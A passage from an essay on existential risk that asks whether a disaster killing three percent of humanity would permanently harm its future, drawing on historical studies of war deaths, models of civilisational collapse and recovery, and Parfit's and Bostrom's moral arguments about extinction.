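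The Soviet government made the shortage of men worse for women. Alarmed by the loss of population, it passed a Family Code in 1944 that freed men from supporting children born outside marriage and made divorce very expensive. Men then had little to gain from marrying, and in Brainerd's preferred model the shortage made even men less likely to marry. In 1926, after earlier wars had caused a milder shortage, divorce was easy and fathers had to support all their children. Brainerd finds no clear effect of the shortage on marriage in that year's census, although the data are poorer. So the lasting damage probably came from the deaths and the law together.

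German women seem to have fared differently. *Unbalanced sex ratios in Germany caused by World War II* finds that women who faced a shortage of men married later and had fewer children when young, but more than made up the difference at older ages. A study that followed these women only to age thirty would have wrongly reported a lasting loss of births. The shortage still changed their lives by delaying marriage and motherhood.

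### Scientists and buildings

A population that has regained its numbers may still lack people with particular skills. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compared two losses to science in Germany and Austria. The Nazi government dismissed many scientists, and Allied bombing later destroyed buildings. Each loss affected some departments much more than others, so Waldinger could compare their later output.

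| Loss of 10 percent | Fall in output, short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 0.2 standard deviations | The fall persisted |
| Buildings and equipment | 0.05 standard deviations | The fall did not persist |

A standard deviation measures how widely output varies between departments. If output followed a bell curve, a department at the 50th percentile would fall to about the 42nd after losing a tenth of its scientists. It would fall only to the 48th after losing a tenth of its buildings, and it would later recover.

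This is a problem for the idea that survivors can rebuild as long as the machinery is intact, because here the people were harder to replace than the machinery. But the dismissals are an imperfect model of mass death, because they removed particular people from particular departments, including some of the best scientists in the world. A disease that killed three percent of everyone would kill about three percent of scientists, and if the effect were proportional, it would be 0.06 standard deviations. Many of the dismissed scientists also kept working abroad, including in Britain and America, so the gap between German departments overstates what science as a whole lost. Research in some fields also depends far more on expensive equipment now than it did in the 1930s, so losing a laboratory in those fields might do more lasting harm today.

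### Russian cities after the Holocaust

Killing can also change how a society works if the victims had a distinct place in it. In *Social Structure and Development*, Acemoglu, Hassan and Robinson (2011) compared Russian cities and administrative districts by how severely the Holocaust struck them. The hardest-hit cities have grown less since. These cities and the hardest-hit districts have also had worse economic and political outcomes since the Soviet Union collapsed, about half a century after the murders.

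They attribute this to the loss of much of the middle class. Before the war, most Russian Jews worked in white-collar occupations, and the Holocaust appears to have left a much smaller middle class. If an equal number of new residents replaced a town's murdered doctors, clerks and traders, its population would return to its earlier size, but its social structure could still be different.

The main objection is that the German occupation harmed these places in other ways besides the murder of their Jewish inhabitants. The Holocaust in Russia took place in the occupied west of the country, where most of the fighting was. Brainerd notes that the Soviet authorities moved more than 1,500 factories east of the Volga, and that nearly 4 percent of the Soviet population shifted from west to east between 1939 and 1951. A western city might have grown slowly after the war because its factories never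 came back. In the working paper, Acemoglu and colleagues (2010) accept that they cannot rule out other causes, though they find the pattern generally robust. Their result is best read as a strong association with a plausible mechanism. Researchers could compare the children of 1919 with their brothers, but they have no pairs of cities that differ only in their exposure to the Holocaust.

### Places that recovered

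The best-known evidence of full recovery comes from Davis and Weinstein's *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), a study of Japanese cities that American bombers damaged to very different degrees in the Second World War. The typical city regained its former place in the ranking of city sizes within about fifteen years. If the damage had been self-perpetuating, the worst-hit cities should have stayed smaller than their pre-war growth implied.

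This result suggests that even large shocks may not permanently change where people live, which fits Waldinger's finding that science recovered from the loss of buildings. The reasons for living in a city, such as a good harbour or a central position on a railway, usually survive bombing.

But Davis and Weinstein's main measure is city size, which is itself a headcount. A city can return to its former size because people move in from the countryside, but the newcomers do not restore the health, schooling or marriages of the people who lived through the raids. Japan's recovery is therefore good evidence against permanent damage to cities as places, but much weaker evidence against lasting harm to the survivors. It does not contradict Brainerd, who measured something else.

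The contrast with Russia may reflect what each disaster destroyed. Bombing killed many people in Japanese cities, but it did not target one social class for extermination across a region. This is a guess based on a few cases, and the two countries also had very different economies and governments after the war.

Together, the studies make the unstated premise hard to defend. Women in Belarus and Ukraine were still childless in 1999 and 2001 because men had died in the 1940s, and a later rise in the birth rate could not change that.

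### What comparing places leaves out

A comparison between regions measures only the part of the damage that differs between them. Suppose that a disaster changes some outcome in region *i* by

change = *c* + *b* × *E*

where *E* is how hard the disaster hit the region, *b* is the local effect of being hit harder, and *c* is the effect on every region alike. For two regions, A and B, the difference in their changes is

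*b* × (*E* in A − *E* in B)

The common effect *c* drops out of the comparison. If a world war cut everyone's schooling by half a year, and by a further tenth of a year in the worst-hit regions, the comparison would show only the tenth of a year. The same happens when economists compare people born in different years within a region, as Brainerd did. Her estimates leave out any harm that the war did to all Russian women, whatever their age.

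The design can also show a loss when the world lost nothing. If a hundred scientists move from A to B, the gap between the two changes by two hundred, but the world total stays the same. The same problem may apply to the growth of Russian cities, since people who avoided one city may have settled in another.

So adding up these estimates does not give the effect on humanity as a whole. The true total could be close to zero, or it could be much larger than the local gaps suggest, for example if a disaster broke up world trade or made governments everywhere more repressive. Measuring *c* directly would require a second world that the disaster did not strike.

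### Long-lasting and permanent damage

Even a large effect on all of humanity would not be an existential catastrophe if it eventually faded. The people Almond studied would be about 107 in 2026, so nearly all of them have died, and whatever harm they suffered in their own bodies ended when they did. Some of the harm may continue through their children, but the longest of these studies covers well under a century.

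Damage to a social structure has no such natural end, because each generation grows up in the society the last one left. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that the Holocaust caused a "permanent change" in the social structure of the places it affected. They wrote less than seventy years after the event, so "permanent" can only mean that the change had not yet reversed.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that a disaster makes humanity's output 10 percent lower, and that half of the remaining gap closes every *h* years. The total loss, measured in years of normal output, is

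0.10 × *h* / ln 2

| Time for half the gap to close | Gap left after 50 years | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 3.1% | about 4 years of output |
| 500 years | 9.3% | about 72 years of output |
| Never | 10% | 100 million years of output over a billion years |

After fifty years, a gap in output that will take centuries to close looks almost the same as a permanent one. With the usual errors in historical data, no fifty-year study could distinguish them, although the total loss from the permanent gap is more than a million times as large. Even that loss would be only a tenth of the future's output, well below Greaves's threshold for an existential catastrophe.

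Showing that such a disaster was existential would require evidence of damage that grows or sustains itself, such as a collapse that stopped civilisation's progress altogether. None of the disasters in these studies had that effect.

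## Whether a smaller disaster could lead to a permanent loss

The death of three percent of humanity would not by itself destroy humanity's long-term potential, but it might set off something that would. The Second World War, which probably killed about that share, did not halt civilisation's progress, but it ended with the first nuclear weapons.

In GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), Nick Beckstead argued that smaller disasters can threaten humanity's whole future. He was writing for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell.

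### Beckstead's argument

Beckstead sorts disasters into two levels. A level 1 event kills hundreds of millions of people, as an extreme pandemic might. A level 2 event ends in human extinction. He doesn't reserve the word "existential" for level 2 events, because under Bostrom's definition a level 1 event could be existential too. Whether it is depends on its long-term consequences, which are very hard to predict.

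His argument has four steps:

1. For almost every danger, a level 1 event is much more likely than a level 2 event.
2. Civilisation would probably recover fully from a level 1 event, but there is some chance that it would not.
3. A failure to recover could cost humanity most of its long-term potential.
4. The total risk to humanity's future from level 1 events is therefore roughly as large as the risk from level 2 events.

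Beckstead gives no probabilities for the last step, so the numbers here are invented. If a level 1 event has a 10 percent chance of happening this century, and humanity has a 1 percent chance of never recovering from it, the risk is

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent

If the chance of an extinction event is also 0.1 percent, the two kinds of event threaten humanity's future equally. In general, they do so when *p*, the chance that a level 1 event destroys humanity's future, is

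*p* = chance of a level 2 event / chance of a level 1 event

If extinction had a 1 percent chance instead, *p* would have to be 10 percent.

For comparison, Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) reproduces median estimates from a 2008 survey on global catastrophic risks. The figure for more than a billion deaths includes extinction, so the last column subtracts the extinction figure from it before dividing.

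| Danger | Over 1 billion dead | Extinction | *p* needed for equal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |
| Nuclear wars | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| All wars | 30% | 4% | 15% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% | 25% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 10% | 5% | 100% |

These figures make Beckstead's conclusion easy to accept for natural pandemics but much harder for engineered ones. The survey is old, though, and a billion deaths is four times the toll of a disaster that kills three percent of humanity. Smaller disasters are more likely, so they need a lower *p*, but their actual *p* is surely lower too.

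In the invented example, level 1 events do as much total damage to the future as extinction events because they happen a hundred times as often, but each one does only a hundredth of the damage. *Two tools for rethinking existential risk* compares such events by expressing the expected damage from a non-extinction event as a share of the damage from extinction. With a *p* of 1 percent, a level 1 event would be far below Greaves's α, so it would be an existential risk factor and not an existential catastrophe.

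Beckstead contrasts his position with the view that humanity would eventually recover from anything short of extinction, with long-term prospects about the same as before. He associates this view with the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two organisations that studied existential risk. If the view were right, *p* would be close to zero, and someone concerned only with the long-term future could almost ignore level 1 events. Beckstead quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the latter institute, who argued that enough people would survive a nuclear war or a deadly virus in stocked bunkers, whereas a superintelligent machine could seek out the survivors.

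Beckstead himself makes an exception for advanced AI. He thinks AI might be about as likely to cause extinction as to cause a lesser catastrophe, in which case step 1 fails.

### The sapling

Beckstead's general reason for thinking that *p* is above zero is that nobody understands why civilisation has progressed so fast in the last few centuries. The historians he consulted disagreed. David Christian thought that some very general features of industrialisation, such as the use of fossil fuels, were bound to appear once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge between generations. Joel Mokyr thought that the Industrial Revolution needed an unusual scientific culture, which arose in Europe and might never have arisen elsewhere. If Mokyr is right, a catastrophe could destroy a scientific culture that survivors would not automatically recreate.

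Beckstead compares humanity to someone who knows little about trees but is looking after a sapling and wants it to become a great redwood. This person could not be confident that the tree would grow as tall if it lost 40 percent of its branches, or went without water for 20 percent longer than ever before.

This argument is reasonable for unprecedented shocks, but a loss of three percent has a precedent. Beckstead observes that the 1918 influenza and the two world wars each seem to have killed less than 5 percent of humanity, and that for the most part they did not jeopardize progress. A toll of 249 million barely meets his definition of a level 1 event, and his worry about unprecedented events applies mainly to much larger ones.

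The analogy also doesn't help us estimate *p*. Ignorance about how progress works is a reason to set *p* above zero, but not a reason to choose 1 percent over 0.01 percent.

Grouping all level 1 events together can therefore be misleading. In the earlier example, they had a 10 percent chance of happening and an average *p* of 1 percent. That average could conceal a large difference:

| Size of disaster (invented figures) | Chance this century | *p* | Risk to humanity's future |
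|---|---|---|---|
| A few percent killed | 9% | 0.1% | 0.009% |
| A much larger share killed | 1% | 9% | 0.09% |

The total is still about 0.1 percent, so Beckstead's conclusion holds for level 1 events as a group. But the smaller disasters are nine times as likely as the larger ones and contribute only a tenth as much risk.

### Collapse after much larger losses

One way for a disaster to destroy humanity's future is through the collapse of civilisation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines this as a large and persistent decline in the capacities that sustain global civilisation, including its technology, economy and institutions. Recovery means regaining enough of these capacities for a viable future, and need not bring back present institutions. The paper adds that an estimate of recovery after a collapse has to make that condition explicit. This matters here because a disaster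 may not cause a collapse at all. The part of *p* that comes from collapse is

chance that the disaster causes a collapse × chance that humanity never recovers from the collapse

Most research concerns the second factor and deals with losses far above three percent. Luisa Rodriguez (2020) considers three cases in a study of whether humanity would soon die out if civilisation collapsed.

| Share killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within about a generation |
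|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. Her main reason is that survivors would live in many scattered groups, which would probably not all fail together. If 8 million people survived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group separately had a 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance that all of them did so would be

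0.99^800 ≈ 1 in 3,000

With 80 groups of 100,000 people, each with a 99 percent chance of dying out, there would be a 45 percent chance that all of them died out. Rodriguez doubts that the risk to a group that large would be so high, but she acknowledges that the calculation understates the danger if the same disease or failed harvest could strike many groups at once.

Rodriguez's analysis only partly supports the view that humanity would recover from anything short of extinction, because it leaves out second catastrophes and centuries of stagnation, which are central to Beckstead's case.

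Rodriguez discusses stagnation in an unfinished draft, published in 2022 with a warning that parts of it are probably wrong. She guesses that survivors who fell back to hunting and gathering would need 100 to 3,700 years to regain modern technology, or 1,000 to 33,000 years on pessimistic assumptions. She estimates the yearly chance of natural extinction at 1 in 870,000, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived. A recovery lasting 1,000 years would then carry an extinction risk of about 0.1 percent. She puts the chance of recovery between 97 and 99.99 percent.

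That range is too narrow because it is based on the assumption that only a natural disaster could prevent recovery. Survivors might also fight each other with old weapons, or lack something that industry needs. Rodriguez herself has become more pessimistic, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for a very long time.

In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (2019), Baum, Armstrong and colleagues expect that survivors who lost agriculture would probably develop it again. They consider recovery and permanent loss about equally likely if survivors had lost industry but still had agriculture. One reason for doubt is that industry began only once, in Britain, although China, Greece, India and Rome had all been intellectually advanced farming societies with large trading networks. Another is that people have already burned the most accessible fossil fuels and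 mined the richest ores. However, survivors could use wind and water power and recover refined metal from ruined cities.

Rodriguez gives more weight to historians who think that Rome and Song-dynasty China came close to industrialising. Baum and colleagues expect survivors to find the accessible reserves of phosphorus, an ingredient of fertiliser, largely used up, while Rodriguez, in a draft, expects no serious shortage for several centuries. A single industrial revolution is too little evidence to settle whether survivors would rebuild industry, and the chance that they never would could plausibly be below one percent or as high as a half.

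### Collapse after a loss of three percent

For a small disaster, the first factor matters more than this dispute. Most of the experts Rodriguez consulted thought it extremely unlikely that critical systems such as food, water and power would fail everywhere, even if half of humanity died. A few, including Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on how to rebuild civilisation, think collapse is likely at a 50 percent death toll or even a lower one, because global supply chains are efficient but fragile. One expert told Rodriguez that some researchers expect the economy to collapse if 40 percent of people are dead or not working, but she found no published source for this.

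Three percent is far below 40 percent, but the 40 percent figure refers to people "not working", not just deaths. A disease that killed three percent of people could make many more ill, and others might stay at home out of fear. Baum and colleagues cite research which found that a pandemic could cause major food shortages by disrupting the supply of labour. Still, Rodriguez counts an event as a collapse of civilisation only if nearly all the world's critical systems fail at once for over six months. With 97 percent of people alive and most infrastructure intact, survivors in many places would almost certainly restore these systems sooner.

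*No Place to Hide?* (2026), a review of regional resilience, finds no place on Earth that could withstand every kind of global catastrophe. Australia does best across the widest range of scenarios, but even it would depend on trade and international cooperation. If a disaster killed three percent of humanity, most of Australia's trading partners would still be there.

If the chance of collapse were one in a thousand, and the chance of never recovering from it were as high as a half, collapse would add only 0.05 percent to *p*. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and nobody seems to have published a careful estimate of the chance of collapse after a death toll of this size.

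A new simulation doesn't provide one either. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) models ten possible futures for civilisation over a thousand years. In each future, civilisation uses up a stock of resources at a steady rate and collapses when the stock runs out or a random hazard strikes. After a dormant period, it regains a fraction of its original stock and starts again.

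In seven of the ten futures, civilisation collapsed in every run. It was active for 38 to 100 percent of the thousand years. The rate at which civilisation used resources and the fraction it regained after a collapse usually mattered most, but in one future the random hazards did.

Blanco and colleagues say that their values for collapse and recovery are assumptions. Their model contains no population, so a disaster either causes a full collapse or does nothing. The model also restores part of the resource stock after every collapse, so it cannot be used to estimate the chance that humanity never recovers. The amount of technology that survives has almost no effect on their results because in their equations technology affects neither resources nor the risk of collapse.

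Near certain thresholds in the model, a slight change in resource use or in the fraction regained greatly changes how long civilisation stays active. If the real world has such thresholds and is close to one, even a small disaster could do disproportionate harm. But the model is not evidence that either condition holds.

### Stalled science and lost time

Even without a collapse, a disaster might stop scientific progress. Beckstead argues that science depends on people who pass on practical knowledge directly to students, and on institutions that support these people. A disaster that mainly struck the few regions strong in science might stall science for decades or end scientific culture. During a stall, another disaster could strike, or people could use up fossil fuels before finding a substitute. If progress never resumed, humanity might never develop important technologies, such as those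 needed to settle space.

Whether this applies to a three percent toll depends on who dies. If the deaths were spread evenly, 97 percent of scientists would survive, along with nearly all their laboratories and students. But three percent of humanity is 249 million people, more than two thirds of the US population, so a concentrated disaster of that size could destroy most of the research in one leading country. Waldinger's work on German science suggests that such a country might take a long time to recover. Scientists elsewhere would continue working, however, so research worldwide would probably slow down rather than stop.

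A slowdown could still do lasting damage in some circumstances. Baum and colleagues compare civilisations that grow exponentially, where one lags behind the other. If growth stops at a maximum size, the later civilisation eventually catches up. If growth stops at a fixed date, the later one stays smaller permanently. For a civilisation that doubles in size every 30 years, a four-year delay would leave it with

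2^(−4/30) ≈ 0.91

of the size it would otherwise have had, a loss of 9 percent. A delay of a hundred years would cost 90 percent, enough to count as existential even on the stricter of Greaves's suggested values for α. But a maximum size seems more realistic, since nothing can double every 30 years for very long. In that case, the delay itself costs little, and the main danger is what might happen in the meantime.

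That danger depends on the yearly risk. If human-made dangers carried an existential risk of 0.1 percent a year until some future technology made humanity safe, delaying that technology by four years would add about 0.4 percent to the total risk. A hundred-year delay would add nearly 10 percent. These figures are also invented, and they assume that the disaster delays the protective technology but not the dangerous ones. If it delayed both equally, the added risk could be much smaller.

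A smaller population might also have less time to deal with falling birth rates. *Population After a Catastrophe* considers a fall to one billion people, about as many as were alive in 1800. If each woman then had four children who survived to adulthood, the population could return to eight billion within three generations. But according to the report, survivors would probably still prefer small families, so the population would peak in the low billions and then decline again.

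A smaller population would have fewer researchers to find a remedy for its decline, and less time before it became too small to sustain modern industry. The report also suggests that societies that escaped the decline might do so through authoritarian government or strict roles for women, although a greater sense of responsibility for the future could have the same effect.

Under the same assumption about small families, a three percent loss would be much less dangerous. If the population halves every 40 years during the decline, as in one of the scenarios of Spears and colleagues, a peak of 2.5 billion instead of 10 billion would mean reaching each later size 80 years sooner. A three percent loss would mean reaching it less than two years sooner.

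### What caused the disaster

Beckstead thinks a catastrophe could strengthen authoritarian governments, reverse the decline in war between states, or allow an intolerant culture to become dominant worldwide. People in such a world might also handle powerful technologies less carefully. Of the mechanisms he describes, these apply best to a disaster that kills a few percent of humanity, because political damage doesn't require an enormous death toll. They also depend heavily on the disaster's cause.

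The Second World War shows how a war of this size can create a new danger. The United States employed more than 130,000 people to build the atomic bomb during the war, according to an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk. The essay also traces the Soviet, Indian, Pakistani and Israeli nuclear programmes to later conflicts. Its author fears that another major war would affect the development of advanced AI in a similar way, because governments at war accept greater risks to get a weapon first. Scientists had discovered nuclear fission before the war, so someone would probably have built the bomb eventually, but the war affected who built it and how soon.

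80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* gives a guess of 0.05 to 2 percent for the chance that war directly causes an existential catastrophe in the next century. Calculating *p* from this also requires the chance of the war itself. If there were a 20 percent chance of a war that killed at least a few percent of humanity, and all of the risk came from such wars, the average *p* would be 0.25 to 10 percent. The value would be lower for a war that killed only three percent, because most of the risk presumably comes from larger wars.

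These figures leave out indirect effects. Effective Thesis' *Preventing Great Power Conflict* warns that a major war could make humanity more vulnerable to a later pandemic, and that hostility between great powers makes it harder to cooperate against shared threats even without a war. A forum post, *great power conflict*, argues that the long-term effects of a war are difficult to evaluate whether or not civilisation collapses, partly because it could change the pace of technology and the balance of power.

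An engineered pandemic that killed three percent would also be alarming because it would show that someone could make and release such a disease, and a later one might be deadlier. As with the laboratory virus discussed earlier, much of this danger would have existed before the outbreak, so it should not all count towards *p*. The outbreak would add to the danger if it inspired imitators or led governments to start weapons programmes. Beckstead recalls that the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret biological weapons programme during the Cold War. A volcanic eruption that killed as many people through famine would not reveal a new weapon or give anyone an obvious model to copy.

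Disasters can also cause one another. In a comment on the GiveWell post, Colin Rust writes that the First World War, which killed only about 1 percent of humanity, arguably caused or worsened both the 1918 influenza and the Second World War. If he is right, the death toll of the first disaster is little help in estimating the toll of the whole sequence.

A long sequence is still unlikely unless each disaster makes the next one more probable. If every disaster that killed three percent had a 30 percent chance of leading to another of the same size, the chance of three more would be

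0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 percent

Four such disasters would kill about 11 percent of humanity in total. If the chance of each disaster leading to another rose from 30 to 50 and then 70 percent as societies weakened, the first would lead to three more in 10.5 percent of cases. Baum and colleagues are persuaded by an earlier study's conclusion that even a series of catastrophes could not easily cause extinction without one decisive event. But a series could do permanent political damage without coming close to causing extinction.

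### Disasters as warnings

A disaster can also make later ones less likely, because people who survived a level 1 event might prepare better for a level 2 event. *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* reports that Covid-19, wildfires, the climate crisis and renewed fear of nuclear war have made the public more aware of global catastrophic risk, which national risk assessments have traditionally overlooked. However, greater awareness does not necessarily lower the risk, and it can fade.

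Beckstead accepted that disasters can act as warnings but thought people draw narrow lessons from them. The 1918 influenza strengthened the case for preparing for pandemics but did much less to make people prepare for nuclear war. Another commenter, Soeren Mindermann, replied that a disaster caused by a failure of international cooperation might teach people to cooperate against other dangers. Beckstead doubted this, since failures of coordination had probably contributed to many wars without making countries much better at cooperating on climate change.

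A setback might also give people more time to prepare for dangerous technologies, if it slowed technology more than social progress. Rust pointed out that the Black Death is usually thought to have improved the lives of surviving peasants in Western Europe, who gained higher wages and more freedom. Beckstead answered that rapid modern progress had not yet begun, so the plague could not have disrupted it. He also saw no reason to expect a catastrophe to slow technology more than social progress. His answer weakens the comparison with the Black Death, but it does not show that a modern disaster would have the opposite effect.

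*Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes of extinction, gives a reason to side with Beckstead. It argues that a civilisation that avoids lesser catastrophes, or deals with them well, will have more resources and be better able to coordinate when a threat of extinction arises. But a world that had never suffered a serious pandemic might see less need to prepare for one.

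A disaster that killed three percent of humanity could either raise or lower existential risk overall, because *p* is probably small. If humanity faced a 2 percent existential risk this century from all other causes, and the disaster added 0.1 percentage points, then precautions that cut the original risk by a twentieth would cancel the increase. If people took precautions only against pandemics, and pandemics accounted for 0.4 of the 2 percentage points, those precautions would have to cut the risk from pandemics by a quarter to cancel it.

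## Moral arguments about lost lives and lost futures

A disaster that killed three percent of humanity would kill 249 million people, even if it left existential risk unchanged. How bad those deaths would be compared with extinction is a moral question that we can't answer by estimating *p*.

### Parfit's comparison

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) asked readers of *Reasons and Persons* to compare peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99 percent of humanity and one that kills everyone.

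Parfit thought the difference between a war that kills 99 percent of humanity and one that kills everyone was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 percent. According to The New York Review of Books, he guessed that most people would think the opposite, and psychologists have since tested that guess.

His reason was the amount of time humanity may have left. In a passage that Alexandrie and Eden quote, he writes that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, whereas civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If this whole possible history were a day, everything so far would have happened in a fraction of a second. A war that killed 99 percent of people today would leave 83 million survivors, whose descendants could still live through nearly all of that history, while a war that killed everyone would prevent those future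 generations from existing.

A catastrophe that kills three percent of humanity falls between peace and the war that kills 99 percent. The table is based on Bostrom's conservative figure of 10^16 future lives and on the assumption that humanity recovers from anything short of extinction.

| Change in outcome | Further deaths | Future lives lost |
|---|---|---|
| From peace to 3 percent killed | 249 million | Comparatively few |
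| From 3 to 99 percent killed | 8.0 billion | Comparatively few |
| From 99 percent to everyone killed | 83 million | 10^16 |

On these figures, extinction is about 40 million times as bad as a three percent toll and more than a million times as bad as a 99 percent toll. Someone who calls the death of three percent minor because extinction is so much worse would therefore have to call the death of 99 percent minor as well. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* quotes Parfit's claim that destroying mankind would be "much worse than most people think". He was not trying to make lesser wars look less bad.

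Like the recovery argument, Parfit's ranking assumes that the population recovers. At today's growth rate, 83 million survivors would need about 550 years to reach 8.3 billion again, a tiny fraction of a billion years. But if the population stayed 99 percent below its old path permanently, the war that killed 99 percent would also have prevented 99 percent of future lives. Killing the survivors would then prevent only the remaining 1 percent, and the people Parfit disagreed with would be right.

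### What a delay costs

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considers a much larger future, in which humanity settles the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own. He takes it to have about 10^13 stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, every second of delay would mean the loss of more than 10 trillion potential lives.

His higher estimate assumes that computers could run human minds. A star could power about 10^42 operations a second, and a human brain performs about 10^17, so the number of lives in each century could be

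10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38

That is about 10^29 lives for every second of delay.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, although these figures seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could bring settlement forward by years or decades at most. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so he thinks cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He says that a standard utilitarian, who wants the greatest total wellbeing, should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

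The same exchange rate gives a value for the death of three percent of humanity, if one treats it purely as a delay. At constant growth the population falls 3.7 years behind. As a share of a billion years, that is

3.7 / 1,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 270 million

If the disaster has more than a 1 in 270 million chance of destroying humanity's future, that risk matters more than the delay. If the chance is one in a million, the risk matters 270 times as much as the delay. This supports the recovery argument's claim that the delay is a small part of the future.

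In absolute terms, however, a 3.7-year delay is enormous. At 10 trillion lives a second, it would mean losing more than 10^21 potential lives, or several trillion for each person killed. So on Bostrom's assumptions, the delay is negligible compared with extinction but vastly worse than the deaths that caused it. Few people will accept that it is worse than the deaths, and there is also an empirical reason to doubt it. A world with three percent fewer people would not necessarily reach the stars 3.7 years later, because most of its scientists and laboratories would survive.

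Both halves assume that a life counts equally whenever someone lives it. If we instead discounted future wellbeing by 1 percent a year, a 3.7-year delay in settling space would reduce the value of settling it by about 3.6 percent, and speed would matter a great deal. Ord rejects such discounting in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, as do most moral philosophers. He adds that experiments suggest people choosing on behalf of others are roughly indifferent to when a benefit arrives.

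Ord plots humanity's value at each moment as a curve over time, and the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. A 3.7-year delay shifts the curve to the right. If humanity ends on a fixed date, such as when the Earth becomes uninhabitable, the shift cuts off the final 3.7 years and adds 3.7 years at about the present level. The loss is the difference in value between those two periods, and it does not grow with the length of the future.

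Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* also considers the possibility that the date of humanity's extinction depends on the pace of progress. Some powerful technology might cause extinction soon after anyone discovers it, in which case faster progress would bring extinction closer. By the same logic, a disaster that delayed the discovery by 3.7 years would delay extinction too. That would not make the disaster good, since it would have killed 249 million people, but knowing that a disaster delays progress is not enough to tell whether it makes the future worse.

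### Lasting gaps and closing gaps

If growth is constant, the delay and the three percent gap describe the same population path, but they can represent very different shares of the future. If the population stays three percent below its old path for as long as humanity lasts, and lives are otherwise as good, the loss on the total view is three percent of future value. If a fixed ceiling limits the population, the gap closes. In the logistic model with a ceiling of 11 billion, the yearly shortfalls add up to about 10 billion years of life, however long humanity survives.

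| Length of humanity's future | Share lost if the gap lasts | Share lost if the gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 3% | 0.09% |
| 1 million years | 3% | 0.00009% |
| 1 billion years | 3% | 0.00000009% |

If humanity survives for a billion years at 11 billion people, a population gap that lasts is a loss more than 30 million times as large as one that closes, even though world population in 2030 would be the same in both cases.

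Alexandrie and Eden use three models of how people decide on family size to examine whether the population gap left by mass deaths would eventually close. It closes in a Malthusian model, where natural resources limit the population, but never closes if social norms determine family size.

In their third model, which the economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker developed, a pandemic has two opposing effects on how many children people have. It leaves land and machines intact, so each survivor has more to work with and earns higher wages. Survivors can therefore afford more children, but time spent raising them costs more in lost earnings. With standard values for the model, Alexandrie and Eden find that the population partly catches up with where it would have been if the toll is below about 13 percent, but falls further behind if the toll is larger. The eventual loss from a three percent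 toll would therefore be less than three percent, though they warn against relying on the exact results.

A war could do more lasting damage than a pandemic with the same death toll. If it destroyed three percent of factories, roads and farms along with three percent of people, each survivor would have as much to work with as before. Wages would not change, so couples would have no new economic reason to have more children, and the three percent gap would last. The population would recover only if it had been limited by natural resources and those resources survived the war.

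Alexandrie and Eden score a disaster by dividing the percentage of all present and future lives lost by the percentage of present lives lost. Extinction scores 100/100, or 1. A disaster that kills three percent of people and leaves the population three percent smaller in every future generation scores 3/3, which is also 1. If the population recovers, the score is close to zero. They assume that governments already spend so that an extra dollar saves as many present lives whether it goes toward preventing small disasters or large ones. A philanthropist concerned with the long term should then spend on the disaster with the highest score. If the population never recovers, preventing the three percent disaster is as good a use of money as preventing extinction. Extinction is 33 times as bad, but the opportunities governments have left to prevent it are also 33 times as expensive.

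That assumption about governments is hard to believe, since few compare dangers so carefully. *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, a forum post on the published version of the paper, adds that nobody can buy protection against only one size of disaster. Spending on pandemic preparedness makes mild, catastrophic and extinction-level pandemics all less likely. So for many policies, it may not matter much which size of disaster is worse.

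### How many people the future will contain

All the figures given so far for extinction depend on how many people would otherwise live. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that such calculations neglect population dynamics because they start from the number of people the Earth or the galaxy could support, rather than the number likely to live there.

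Estimates of how many people are yet to be born differ enormously. The philosopher William MacAskill estimates about 50 quadrillion if humanity survives on Earth for 500 million years. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project only another 20 to 30 billion if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman.

On their projection, a death toll of three percent looks much worse relative to extinction. If later birth rates stayed the same, 600 to 900 million fewer people would be born, in addition to the 249 million deaths. The loss from extinction would be about 33 times as large by either count, instead of 40 million times. Thorstad himself notes that a war or famine in the coming decades might reduce the number of future people by a hundredth to a tenth as much as extinction would. Parfit's ranking reverses because, if 99 percent of people died, the survivors would have only 200 to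 300 million descendants.

One reply is that birth rates will not stay low, because religious groups with large families might come to make up most of humanity, or technology might make it easier to raise children. Thorstad answers that birth rates are falling even in the groups with the most children, and that children from large families do not reliably have large families themselves. Washing machines and disposable nappies also failed to stop the decline. These are good reasons not to count on a recovery, but they do not rule one out over thousands of years.

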